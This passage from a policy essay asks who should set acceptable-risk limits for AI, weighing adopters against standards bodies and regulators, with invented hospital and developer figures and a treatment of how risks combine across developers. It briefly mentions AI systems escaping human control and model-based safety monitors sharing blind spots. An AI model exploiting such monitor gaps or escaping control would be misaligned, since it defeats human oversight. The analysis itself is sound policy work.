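The argument has some force for Milton, the invented hospital that accepts up to 100 missed sepsis cases a year but would miss 150 without its alert. If the national limit were ten, Ashford's figure, Milton might switch the alert off, and its staff would then miss 50 more cases a year.

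But the fact that alternatives differ shows only that limits should vary, not that adopters should set them. In other industries, public bodies already set limits that vary between uses. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets American aviation's limit on catastrophic failures. They also report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

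Even if limits should vary, the case for letting adopters choose them depends on adopters being better informed than anyone else who might do so. NIST notes that a developer often does not know how customers will use its system, which supports letting a hospital decide for its own wards. But it also warns that a customer may not recognise that its use carries different risks from those the developer considered. The case is weaker still for a frontier developer, which releases one model to millions of people and cannot know what each of them would otherwise have done.

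Fischhoff and colleagues also concluded that many decisions about acceptable risk depend on how people define the problem, including which options they consider. If Milton's managers compare the alert at its present setting with no alert, they will keep it. If they also consider Ashford's setting with two extra nurses to answer the alarms, missing 100 cases looks much worse. Whoever lists the options can largely determine the answer, and an adopter has a reason to leave out the expensive ones.

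Alternatives differ even within a single use, and no regulator can study every hospital's staffing. This justifies giving adopters some discretion, but not unlimited discretion. Under ALARP, HSE's upper boundary applied to every nuclear plant, while each operator weighed the cost of further precautions at its own site. Fischhoff and colleagues wanted the public and its representatives to take part in decisions, rather than letting companies decide for themselves. They also wanted government to coordinate its treatment of different hazards so that decisions would build up "dependable precedents".

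### Nobody can measure AI risk well enough

A limit on AI risk would be binding only if people could tell when a system exceeded it, as drivers and police can with a speed limit. Nobody can yet estimate most AI risks that closely, so defenders of leaving the limit to adopters conclude that drafters should not set a number.

Ziosi and colleagues provide much of the evidence that estimates are poor. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter test results, and testers may give a model less computing power or worse tools than its later users will have. Many safeguards are too new to have a track record. When the paper appeared in April 2026, there was little historical data on loss of control over AI. Harms such as discrimination are difficult to express as a probability and a severity.

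Researchers are developing better methods, including one described by Ziosi and colleagues that breaks a harm into steps. For a ransomware attack on a small business, the steps might be collecting email addresses, writing the malware and composing a convincing message. An analyst estimates how often criminals would succeed without AI, uses a model's test scores to judge how much the model would help at each step, and combines the results into an overall estimate. Researchers have applied this approach to nine kinds of cyber risk. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the link between test scores and what criminals can do in practice, and that link is still weak.

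The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an association of frontier developers, compares AI with aviation. Aviation regulators could limit the probability of a catastrophic failure because they had data from experience and understood how aircraft fail. AI developers lack that history, and their models may fail in new ways. The Forum therefore considers capability thresholds an effective compromise for now, but accepts that risk thresholds (examined in detail by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung) could guide decisions more directly once reliable estimates exist.

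As an invented example, suppose that between 1,000 and 10,000 people a year try to use a model to attack hospitals, its safeguards fail to stop between 0.1% and 5% of them, and a fifth of those who get through do serious damage. That could mean anywhere from 0.2 to 100 serious attacks a year. If the law allowed five, nobody could show whether the company had complied.

If the company set its own limit of five, it still could not tell whether it was below that limit, because its estimate would run from 0.2 to 100. Poor measurement makes any limit hard to apply, so it is no reason to prefer the adopter's judgement to a public one. NIST itself observes that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. A company that goes ahead anyway has resolved the doubt in its own favour, whereas a public body could require even the highest plausible estimate to be below five.

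Regulators of toxic chemicals faced a similar problem. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) came from a committee that Congress had called for during bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The committee concluded that the basic problem was how little scientists knew about the hazards, and recommended that all federal agencies use the same "inference guidelines", which fix in advance how to reason from incomplete data.

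For example, suppose that 10% of rats develop tumours at 100 times the dose people normally receive. If risk falls in proportion to dose, one person in a thousand will develop a tumour. If doses below some threshold are harmless, perhaps nobody will. Under a guideline, every assessor starts from the same assumption and can depart from it where there is good evidence for doing so. The committee responded to poor data with a common rule, whereas most AI frameworks leave the decision to each adopter.

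Uncertainty is also normal in risk assessment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk Assessment and Regulation in the Federal Government*, assessors never have enough evidence to determine an exact probability, and people use risk assessment when causes and outcomes are significantly uncertain. If a public limit required exact measurement, no government could set one for any rare disaster.

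The best argument for leaving the limit to companies is that they hold the test results and usage records, and can weigh evidence that nobody can reduce to a number. Ziosi and colleagues share some of this concern, since a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. But having the evidence only qualifies a company to estimate the risk, not to decide how much is acceptable.

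Ziosi and colleagues class the inconsistency between developers' acceptance criteria as a shortcoming in implementation, a category for problems that remain despite apparent consensus, rather than as a lack of scientific consensus. They name regulators and standards bodies, as well as developers, among those best placed to work on it. The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that setting risk thresholds involves difficult trade-offs between values, and it thinks people from across the AI lifecycle should discuss these together.

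The measurement argument also applies to only some uses of AI. Milton can count most of its missed sepsis cases, because the patients become seriously ill. A recruitment company can have people recheck a sample of rejected applicants. Measurement is hardest for rare catastrophes involving frontier models, where a mistake would also do the most damage.

### The drafters lack the authority

NIST does not regulate AI companies, and ISO is a private federation of national standards bodies. Neither has a mandate to decide how much harm the public should bear, so both were right not to set a limit for everyone.

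Even if NIST recommended a figure for acceptable risk without imposing it, the figure might soon become binding in practice. Courts could treat it as the measure of reasonable care, and large customers could write it into their contracts. NIST would then have set a national rule that no legislature had voted on.

This is a good reason for restraint, although the ISO/IEC safety guide lets committees judge the risk of particular products. It is easier to defend a private committee that decides how hot a kettle's handle may get than one that decides how often software may violate somebody's rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino were thinking of decisions about rights when they questioned the legitimacy of Europe's standards bodies.

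The more serious objection is that the adopter lacks this authority too. A hospital's board can decide how to spend the hospital's money, but nobody authorized it to decide how many missed sepsis cases the local population should bear. NIST is at least part of an elected government and invited public comments on its drafts. If lack of authority disqualifies NIST, it disqualifies a software company even more clearly. The adopter chooses because it has to act and nobody else has already decided.

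A defender might answer that the adopter's choice is only provisional, because a legislature can set a limit at any time and NIST tells organisations to follow existing rules first. By not setting a limit itself, NIST leaves the question open for bodies that have the authority to set one.

That explains why NIST named no figure, but it could still have advised organisations with no guideline to follow to consult their regulator or publish the tolerance they chose. ISO could require every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to include the limit that the auditor used. Both bodies routinely write process requirements like these, and neither would need authority over the limit itself to do so.

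The argument does not apply to the others who write AI frameworks. The EU's legislature had the authority to define "acceptable" in Article 9, and California's could have set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Fischhoff and colleagues thought the responsibility lay with legislatures, which should give regulatory agencies "clear, feasible, predictable mandates". A frontier developer that writes its own policy is both the drafter and the adopter, so it can hardly claim the authority to accept a risk but not to state how much risk it accepts.

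### How much risk to accept is a value judgement

Scientists can estimate how many people a product will harm, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how much harm is acceptable. A technical body that sets a limit presents its own values as though they were scientific findings. It should therefore explain how to assess risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

The National Research Council drew the best-known version of this distinction. For the Council, risk assessment uses the available facts to define how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. In risk management, officials choose between regulatory options by combining the assessment with social, economic and political concerns. The Council's committee wanted agencies to keep the two clearly separate so that readers could tell the scientific findings from the reasons for a regulation. Howard Latin, a law professor,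 describes risk management under this model as a political activity that determines whether a risk is tolerable. NIST appears to follow the same division, since it explains how to study a risk and lets managers decide whether to accept it.

However, the managers in the 1983 report were public officials at four federal regulators, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. In NIST's framework, the managers work for the adopter. The National Research Council wanted to distinguish value judgements from science, but it did not propose giving those judgements to the companies that made the chemicals.

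The committee also advised against moving risk assessment into a separate organisation, because assessors and managers need to communicate. By that standard, it is acceptable for OpenAI's safety group to assess a model and its chief executive to decide whether to release it, but the chief executive does not answer to the public.

Later critics doubted that anyone could separate the two tasks cleanly. *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?* (2010) describes a long-standing complaint that assessors make value judgements to which stakeholders have no access. In the rat example, assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose protects the public but may burden a manufacturer needlessly. Assuming that a safe dose exists avoids that burden but may leave the public at risk. A scientist who picks either assumption partly decides whom to protect from a mistake. The National Research Council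 recognised this, called such choices "risk assessment policy" and asked agencies to state the basis for them in writing.

AI frameworks contain many such choices. NIST made one when it decided which harms to list, and the White House made another when it told NIST which references to remove. Because NIST has made or accepted decisions like these, it cannot claim to leave all questions of value to others.

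A defender can reply that a rough separation of facts and values is better than none. Fischhoff and colleagues believed that no process for choosing between risky options is free of values, but they also thought debates become much clearer when people try to keep the two apart. Listing the harms an adopter should consider is also a smaller step than deciding how many deaths the adopter is allowed to cause. Both points are fair, and they support NIST's decision not to name a figure.

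But the reasons for separating risk assessors from risk managers make it harder to defend letting a company choose its own acceptable risk. *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?* gives two reasons: citizens want risk management to serve society's goals, which is an obvious reason to have publicly elected risk managers, and they do not want political views to influence the science. A company's executives are not elected, and they have a commercial interest in what the assessment finds.

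### A fixed limit would deter adopters or go out of date

Organisations can ignore a voluntary framework. If it contained a strict limit, those that could not meet it might abandon the framework and lose its other advice. Technology also changes faster than committees can revise documents. In its 2021 concept paper, NIST wrote that a voluntary framework would "permit the flexibility for innovation" and could develop along with the technology. On this view, drafters prevent more harm by leaving the limit out.

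Whether they do depends on how many adopters a limit would drive away. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 600 companies would adopt a framework without a limit, and each would prevent three harmful incidents a year, or 1,800 in total. With a limit, each adopter would prevent six. Including the limit would be better if 400 companies still adopted the framework, since they would prevent 2,400 incidents, but worse if only 200 did, since they would prevent 1,200. NIST gave no evidence in its concept paper about which case is more realistic.

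A law is different because a company cannot opt out of it and keep selling the product. Someone who defends leaving the limit to adopters could reply that a strict law would keep useful AI off the market. NIST's concept paper suggested that organisations consider "the cost of not using AI", and in a hospital, patients could die without it. This is a good reason to choose the limit carefully. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, but that is only an argument against a limit of zero.

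The risk of a limit going out of date is easiest to see with computing power, which the EU uses for its systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same level of ability, then after three years they could match a model at the threshold with one twenty-seventh of the computing. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that developers may be able to build high-risk systems with less computing than people once believed, and recommends using compute thresholds only as an initial filter.

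Computing power is a stand-in for risk, so a threshold based on it goes out of date as training methods improve. A limit on the harm itself should last longer. American aviation's figure of one in a billion, for which Ziosi and colleagues cite guidance from 1988, has outlasted several generations of aircraft. People may come to expect more safety, but their expectations change much more slowly than AI does.

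The defender can best respond by combining this argument with the one about measurement. If nobody can apply a limit on harm to frontier models yet, drafters have to use a stand-in such as computing power or a test score, and stand-ins go out of date quickly. NIST promised a "living document" in 2021 but has not yet replaced its 2023 text. If NIST had included a limit based on a cybersecurity test, the best models might have exceeded it long ago.

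Companies can move faster, as Anthropic's two changes to its threshold for automated research showed. But that speed lets them loosen inconvenient limits as well as correct outdated ones. The need for speed is a reason to have the limit set by a body that can act quickly, which could be a regulator with enough expert staff.

### What is left for the adopter to choose

Four of the five arguments can justify only the drafter's decision not to set a limit. NIST and ISO lack the authority to set one and have no special expertise in values, so they have good reason not to name a figure, but they should state that they have left the limit open. The argument that a limit could deter adopters applies mainly to voluntary frameworks, and the argument that it could go out of date applies to documents that take years to revise. Poor measurement justifies leaving out a numerical risk threshold for frontier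 models until estimates improve, but not for systems whose errors people can count.

The argument from alternatives goes further, since it justifies variation between uses and some discretion for adopters below a common ceiling. It justifies completely free choice only where the adopter knows the alternatives better than anyone else and bears the harm itself. A company that uses AI to organise its own stockroom meets both conditions. If the software misplaces one box in fifty, the company loses the time spent looking for it and can decide whether a better system is worth the money. At Milton, patients bear the harm when the alert misses a case, so the argument does not justify giving Milton completely free choice.

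## The objection that adopters accept risk on behalf of other people

Milton's managers decide to accept up to 100 missed sepsis cases a year, but the people who may die are its patients. Risk tolerance is supposed to be an organisation's readiness to bear a risk itself, yet NIST notes that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities".

### Bearing a risk and imposing one

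The idea of risk tolerance works well for an organisation's own losses. If an investment fund's owners know that it bets their money on new companies, their willingness to lose that money is a good reason to let the fund make those bets. AI adopters also face losses of their own, such as lawsuits and lost customers, but their willingness to bear those losses does not give them permission to impose other losses on patients or job applicants.

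Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, notes that people have less choice about the risks a whole society shares, such as those from liquefied gas plants, than about individual risks such as eating saturated fat. AI creates both kinds. Someone who asks a chatbot for a diet plan has chosen to rely on it, but a job applicant seldom chooses the software that ranks applications. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), a research group at Georgetown University, writes that frontier developers have substantial discretion over "the level of risk they are willing to impose on society", and that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution.

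### Where the developer and society break even

Suppose a developer could earn $2 billion by releasing a model, which would also bring other people benefits worth $3 billion. There is some chance that the model will cause $1 trillion of harm. The developer is worth $100 billion and cannot lose more than that, so other people would bear the remaining $900 billion. (All the figures are invented.)

The developer breaks even if the chance of disaster is 2%, because 2% of $100 billion is $2 billion. Society as a whole, including the developer, gains $5 billion and could lose $1 trillion, so it breaks even at 0.5%. If the chance is between 0.5% and 2%, the developer expects to profit from a release that makes society worse off.

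| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain | Everyone else's | Society's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $1.75 billion | $0.75 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 0.4% | $1.6 billion | −$0.6 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion | −$6 billion | −$5 billion |
| 2% | $0 | −$15 billion | −$15 billion |

The developer receives 40% of the benefits but bears only 10% of the harm, so it can accept four times the probability that society can. This multiple depends only on the two shares, not on the sums of money involved. For the company that uses AI only in its own stockroom, both shares are 100%, so its limit matches society's.

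The calculation uses expected losses, but many people would want more caution than that about a catastrophe, which would push society's figure below 0.5%. The developer's managers might also accept only a risk well below 2%, because they care about the public or fear for their own families. Anthropic's pause suggests that some managers do hold back, but a framework that leaves the limit open doesn't require them to.

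### When the adopter is too cautious

The same arithmetic can make an adopter stricter than the public would want. Suppose a small company has software that finds tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and plans to sell it cheaply to clinics in poor countries. The company would earn $1 million, and patients would gain health benefits worth $99 million. A hidden fault might cause $1 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $100 million.

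The company breaks even at a 1% chance of the fault and society at 10%. At 4%, the company expects to lose $3 million by selling the software, although society would gain $60 million. Its managers will probably not sell it, so some patients will go undiagnosed.

The accounting scholar Michael Power describes a similar problem among auditors. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) distinguishes primary risks, which an organisation handles on behalf of others, from secondary risks to the organisation itself, such as blame and financial penalties. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is losing money or reputation. Power observes that auditors hesitate to give public opinions on whether a company's controls are effective because they worry about liability. The company with the tuberculosis software would likewise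 be managing its secondary risk sensibly, but its patients would be worse off. In a case like this, a public body that set the limit might have to loosen it.

### Starr's factor of 1,000

Most people think that a risk somebody imposes on them needs a better justification than one they choose. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure the difference in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He assumed that society had found acceptable balances, through trial and error, between the benefits of technology and the deaths it caused, and that accident records would reveal them. He plotted the risk of death against the benefit for a number of activities and concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the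 benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

If the factor of 1,000 were reliable, regulators could use it to set limits. Suppose climbers accept a one-in-1,000 chance of death each year. A company that imposed a risk on the public for a similar benefit would then have to keep each person's yearly chance of death below one in a million.

In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted Starr's data and found the results too sensitive to his assumptions to support a figure like this. The line for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen removed it, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit instead of the cube. The lines for voluntary and involuntary risks also crossed, so no single ratio separated them.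 Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave about $100.

Otway and Cohen thought that personal control over a risk and the chance to avoid it are important to whether people accept it. They also noted that Starr had attached proper caveats to his figures, but that others often left out these caveats when they cited him.

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated a 1978 survey by Fischhoff and colleagues, asking 75 Americans to rate 30 activities and technologies. Respondents placed motor vehicles and commercial aviation nearer the voluntary end of the scale, although Starr had counted both as involuntary. They also tended to see involuntary risks as new, hard to control and poorly understood by the people facing them. The risks from a frontier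 model arguably have all of these features, so it is difficult to tell how much of the public's unease comes from the lack of choice.

Even a precise ratio would show only what people have put up with. Otway and Cohen point out that the people in Starr's records made their decisions with imperfect information. Some of them may also have had no practical way to object, so their behaviour is weak evidence that they gave anyone permission.

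### When imposing a risk is justified

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. The right can't be absolute, because anyone who drives through a town slightly endangers everybody there. If each resident had a veto, people would block one another in what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". He therefore works through a series of rules for when somebody may override the right.

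The usual rule in risk analysis allows a risk if the total benefits outweigh it. Hansson objects that this permits harming one person to benefit others, and gives the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means ten. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

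A stricter rule would allow a risk only if the person facing it gains more than she loses. That would stop nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian gets nothing from most of the cars that pass her. Hansson then allows people to exchange risks, as drivers do when they endanger one another and all benefit from being able to drive. People also exchange different kinds of risk. One person may live near a factory whose products she never buys and use goods from another factory that endangers someone else.

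Hansson suggests that a risk is permissible if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed to it. In an equitable system, each person receives a fair share of the advantages. Without this requirement, the system could give one class all the dangerous jobs and leave it barely better off than it would be outside society.

When the developer's chance of causing a disaster is 0.4%, the release passes the standard test because society as a whole expects to gain $1 billion. But it fails Hansson's test, because everyone other than the developer expects to lose $0.6 billion, unless some wider arrangement makes up their loss. The developer could make it up by paying them $1 billion in advance. The developer would still expect to gain $0.6 billion, and everyone else would expect to gain $0.4 billion. If the chance of disaster were 1%, no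 payment could leave both sides better off, because there would be no overall gain to divide.

Hansson gives no number for the limit. He doubts that a theory of rights can determine how small a probability must be before the right lapses, and cites Robert Nozick's observation that under such theories even stealing a penny is a violation. Philosophers still disagree about how to define the right. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, proposes to solve the puzzles by rethinking the concept of risk rather than the concept of rights. But under Hansson's rule, an adopter must justify exposing each person to the risk, and a favourable total is not enough.

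### A vaccine trial and a model release

Suppose a company tests a vaccine on 1,000 healthy adults, each of whom has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious reaction. The researchers explain the risk, volunteers can leave at any time, and the company pays to treat any injury. A volunteer who joins on these terms has accepted the risk herself, so the company has not accepted it on her behalf.

Her consent settles most of the question. But if the company recruited only people who badly needed the money and planned to sell the vaccine only to the rich, Hansson could still object that the arrangement was unfair. An independent ethics committee would also normally review the trial, so the company would not set the limit alone, even with 1,000 willing volunteers.

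A model release is harder to justify. Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes risks that people take voluntarily, risks imposed on people who accept them, and risks imposed on people who do not. A single release can involve all three. Users have chosen the model and may have agreed to its terms, but criminals could also use it to shut down the computers at a hospital, harming a nurse there who never used the model or agreed to anything. The developer can't ask eight billion people for consent, and requiring everyone's consent would let one person block even a harmless release.

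The developer's best argument is that the nurse belongs to a social system that works to her advantage. She may benefit from medicines that AI helps to discover, just as she benefits from factories she has never heard of. This is a good argument if the probability of disaster is low enough, but on the invented figures it fails at 1%. If the benefits and harms to other people were spread evenly across the world's population, the nurse would gain about 38 cents and expect to lose about $1.12.

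The argument also assumes that a person's gains and losses even out over many small risks. Hansson points out that extreme events such as a nuclear war cannot even out, and if an AI catastrophe killed the nurse, she would receive no later benefits to offset her loss. Whether the system treats her fairly also depends on taxes, courts, compensation and regulation. The developer controls none of these, so it is badly placed to declare the exchange fair on her behalf.

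### Whether leaving the limit open is neutral

NIST and ISO might say that they stay neutral by not setting a limit on acceptable risk. Critics reply that this favours the adopter, which can go ahead unless somebody else stops it.

The Adam Smith Institute's *Risky Business* uses pollution to explain the underlying problem. A market can't price pollution until somebody settles whether a resident is entitled to clean air, in which case the factory must pay her to accept its smoke, or the factory is entitled to pollute, in which case she must pay it to stop. Where nobody has limited an AI risk, developers can act as though they were entitled to impose it, and people who object have to pay for a lawsuit or a campaign.

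People who choose a risk are in a better position because they can pay for more safety. A 1991 Cato Institute article reports that buyers paid more for safer cars, at a rate of about $4 million per expected death avoided. A job applicant, however, cannot buy a more accurate version of the software an employer uses.

NIST can fairly answer that it did not create this situation. Companies could release AI systems before it wrote its framework, and the framework gives them no new legal permission. The charge of bias is more convincing when regulators or customers treat a sound process as evidence that a company's risk limit is acceptable.

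Power describes how British regulators had begun to inspect organisations less if their internal controls seemed effective. Under that policy, an adopter with tidy procedures and a lenient risk limit could attract less scrutiny than a disorganised one with a strict limit. Auditors have tended to give opinions on management's processes, and Power worries that control systems may "project ideas of controllability which are unjustified". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could give unjustified confidence to a patient or customer who doesn't know that the auditor took the adopter's limit as given.

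In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) blamed the financial crisis partly on an "impoverished" idea of risk appetite. Power argued that risk management had followed "the logic of the audit trail", and that boards should understand risk appetite as the result of a continuing process that involves values as much as measurements. By that standard, an adopter that only records a tolerance and shows that it stayed within it has missed the most important part, which is that process.

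Power's evidence comes from accounting and finance, and he says some of it is impressionistic. It does not show that people misread AI certificates. But his account is plausible, and it does not depend on anyone acting dishonestly. It is another reason to print the adopter's limit on the certificate.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can make adopters pay for some of the harm they cause to others. Suppose Milton had to pay an average of $100,000 for each of the 90 extra cases it misses each year under its looser limit. The total would be $9 million, and hiring more nurses to answer the alarms would look cheap by comparison. Liability works well here because the hospital can afford the damages and many families could trace the harm to a missed alert.

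It works much less well when victims cannot prove what caused their loss. Hansson imagines two chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five in every 1,000 people exposed to it. One causes a liver cancer that hardly anybody else gets, so each victim knows the cause. The other raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, and researchers cannot distinguish the increase from chance. An applicant whom recruitment software wrongly rejects is often in the lung cancer patient's position. Some employers would probably have rejected her anyway, and she may never learn that the software made a mistake.

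Liability also fails when the damages exceed what the adopter can pay. The developer in the invented example loses $100 billion whether its model causes $100 billion of harm or $1 trillion. A safeguard that cut the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion would save other people $500 billion, but the developer would still lose $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for the safeguard.

If the developer could pay for all the harm, it would become too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but receive only 40% of the benefits. It would risk $1 trillion to earn $2 billion and break even at a 0.2% chance of that harm, well below society's limit of 0.5%. To match society's limit, it would have to face a loss of $400 billion, or 40% of the harm. Courts normally base damages on what the victims lost, not on how much of the benefit went to other people.

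Insurance can make an adopter take a future disaster seriously, because the adopter has to pay the premium now. If the law required the developer to insure against the full $1 trillion, and the chance of disaster were 1%, a fair premium would be $10 billion. That is five times what the developer would earn, so it would not release the model. If insurance were voluntary, the developer would probably cover only its own $100 billion. The fair premium would then be $1 billion, and the developer would still release the model because it would make a profit of $1 billion.

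Compulsory insurance compensates victims only if the insurer can pay. A $1 trillion claim could bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer, again leaving victims without most of their compensation. The insurer would also need to know whether the chance of disaster is closer to 0.1% or 5%, which nobody can yet estimate well for frontier models. Power includes insurers among the institutions that increasingly protect themselves from blame and loss, and insurers can do so by excluding catastrophes from their policies. Insurance is more promising for frequent, moderate harms, where insurers can learn from past claims.

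### Sector law, reputation and consultation

Sector law protects people best when a regulator can reject the risk limit itself, as HSE could at nuclear sites. Where the rules mostly concern process, as they do for sepsis care in New York, the adopter may still choose how much harm to accept. Sector law also fits general-purpose models poorly, because a single model could contribute to medical errors, fraud and cyberattacks.

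An adopter that harms the public can lose customers even if it breaks no law. Power gives the example of Shell, which planned in 1995 to dispose of the old Brent Spar oil installation at sea. Campaigners organised a boycott of its petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and Shell lost money and carried out a sweeping internal review. But reputation depends on what the public notices and believes, and the boycott may have punished the better choice, since disposal at sea was the least environmentally harmful option according to the calculations.

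The public may also know too little to judge a frontier developer. CSET notes that under the EU's Code of Practice, companies have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances. Reputational damage, like liability, also can't cost a company more than it is worth.

Consultation deals with the objection more directly, since the people at risk can say what they would accept. They may also know things that the developer does not. Clinicians misused the stroke triage tool for diagnosis, and the ACLU suggests that health workers could have predicted the misuse if they had helped design the tool. The ACLU also wants people to be able to contest an AI system's decisions and opt out of being evaluated by it without penalty. An applicant who can ask for a human reviewer has some choice about the risk, though she may fare no better.

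Power supports involving the public because risks fall unevenly, but he notes that organisations can use consultation to protect their reputations. An adopter that only listens can hear every objection and still leave its risk limit unchanged. This is why the ACLU wants affected communities to be "key decision-makers". Milton could do this by giving a panel of patients a vote on whether to spend money on more nurses or accept more missed cases. A frontier developer would find it much harder, because the people its model could harm include nearly everyone, and no panel it appointed would have the authority to accept the risk on their behalf.

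## What separate limits add up to

A patient at Milton, the invented hospital with the looser limit on missed sepsis cases, faces Milton's risk and not Ashford's, however many other hospitals buy the same alert. But a pandemic started with the help of an AI model would reach people who had never used the model, so every frontier developer's limit on harms like that affects everyone.

Separate limits can suit harms that stay with one adopter's users. Milton's limit may be too high, but it doesn't affect Ashford's patients, and a regulator could tighten it without involving Ashford. For harms that reach everyone, the public faces the total risk from all adopters, and no adopter sets a limit on that total.

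### Adding up the risks

Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, so each has a 99% chance of getting through the year without one. Suppose also that their failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one company makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all ten get through the year is then 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90.4%. That leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe. For developers with risks r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, the formula is:

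Combined risk = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Each of the ten developers could truthfully report that it had kept to an annual limit of 1%. If all ten stayed at that level of risk for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

A limit on part of a risk therefore has to be stricter than a limit on the whole. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American rocket launches. The industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. By the same logic, ten developers could keep their combined risk to 1% only if each stayed at about 0.1%. Twenty would each have to stay at about 0.05%, but a developer that sets its own limit does not control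 how many others there will be.

Real developers would also choose different limits. Take five with yearly risks of 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 2%.

| Change | Combined risk per year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| The four strictest developers eliminate their risk entirely | 2.0% |
| The laxest developer halves its risk | 1.2% |
| The laxest developer cuts its risk to 0.1% | 0.3% |

The four careful companies would hardly reduce the total risk to the public, however much they spent on further safeguards. Halving the risk at the laxest company would reduce the total more than four times as much as eliminating the risk at the other four.

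The formula assumes that each new developer brings a risk of its own, which is more plausible for some dangers than for others. If ten companies each train a system that might escape human control, there are ten separate chances of an escape, but if their models could all help the same few terrorists, the total risk may be much less than ten times that of one company. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries both assumptions in an economic model of competing labs. In the main version, the industry's total hazard is fixed for any given pace of research and divided among the labs. When each lab instead has a fixed hazard of its own, the total risk rises as labs join, even if each does less research. Gan also finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. The model's numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not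 forecasts.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale. The study acknowledges that biases may have inflated these figures, but notes that many risk frameworks would class a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. Together, the five developers in the table would reach about 10.6% over five years, even though four of them would have kept to strict limits.

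### When failures come together

Developers' failures may not be independent. If all ten developers with a 1% risk would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1% a year instead of 9.6%. However their failures are related, the combined risk cannot be lower than the largest single risk or higher than the sum of them all. The combined risk is therefore between 1% and 10% for the ten equal developers, and between 2% and 2.22% for the five unequal ones, where the laxest developer accounts for most of the total.

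Correlation makes developers' failures happen together without changing their average number. If ten developers each fail once a century on average, they will have about one failure every ten years between them if their failures are independent, or ten at once every hundred years if they are perfectly correlated. The correlated case is better if a single failure would end civilisation. If people can recover from one failure, the correlated case may be worse, because the organisations that could have helped are failing too.

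Correlated failures are harmful when safeguards are supposed to back one another up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent a disaster. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so the nine extra techniques add no protection. The same would apply if companies relied on one another's models to catch dangerous behaviour and all the models had the same blind spot.

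There is some evidence that models from different companies share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. However, some questions are simply hard, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about shared errors can change drastically depending on how researchers account for that difficulty. Wrong answers on test questions are also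 very different from safety failures, but these results are a reason not to assume that different companies' models fail independently.

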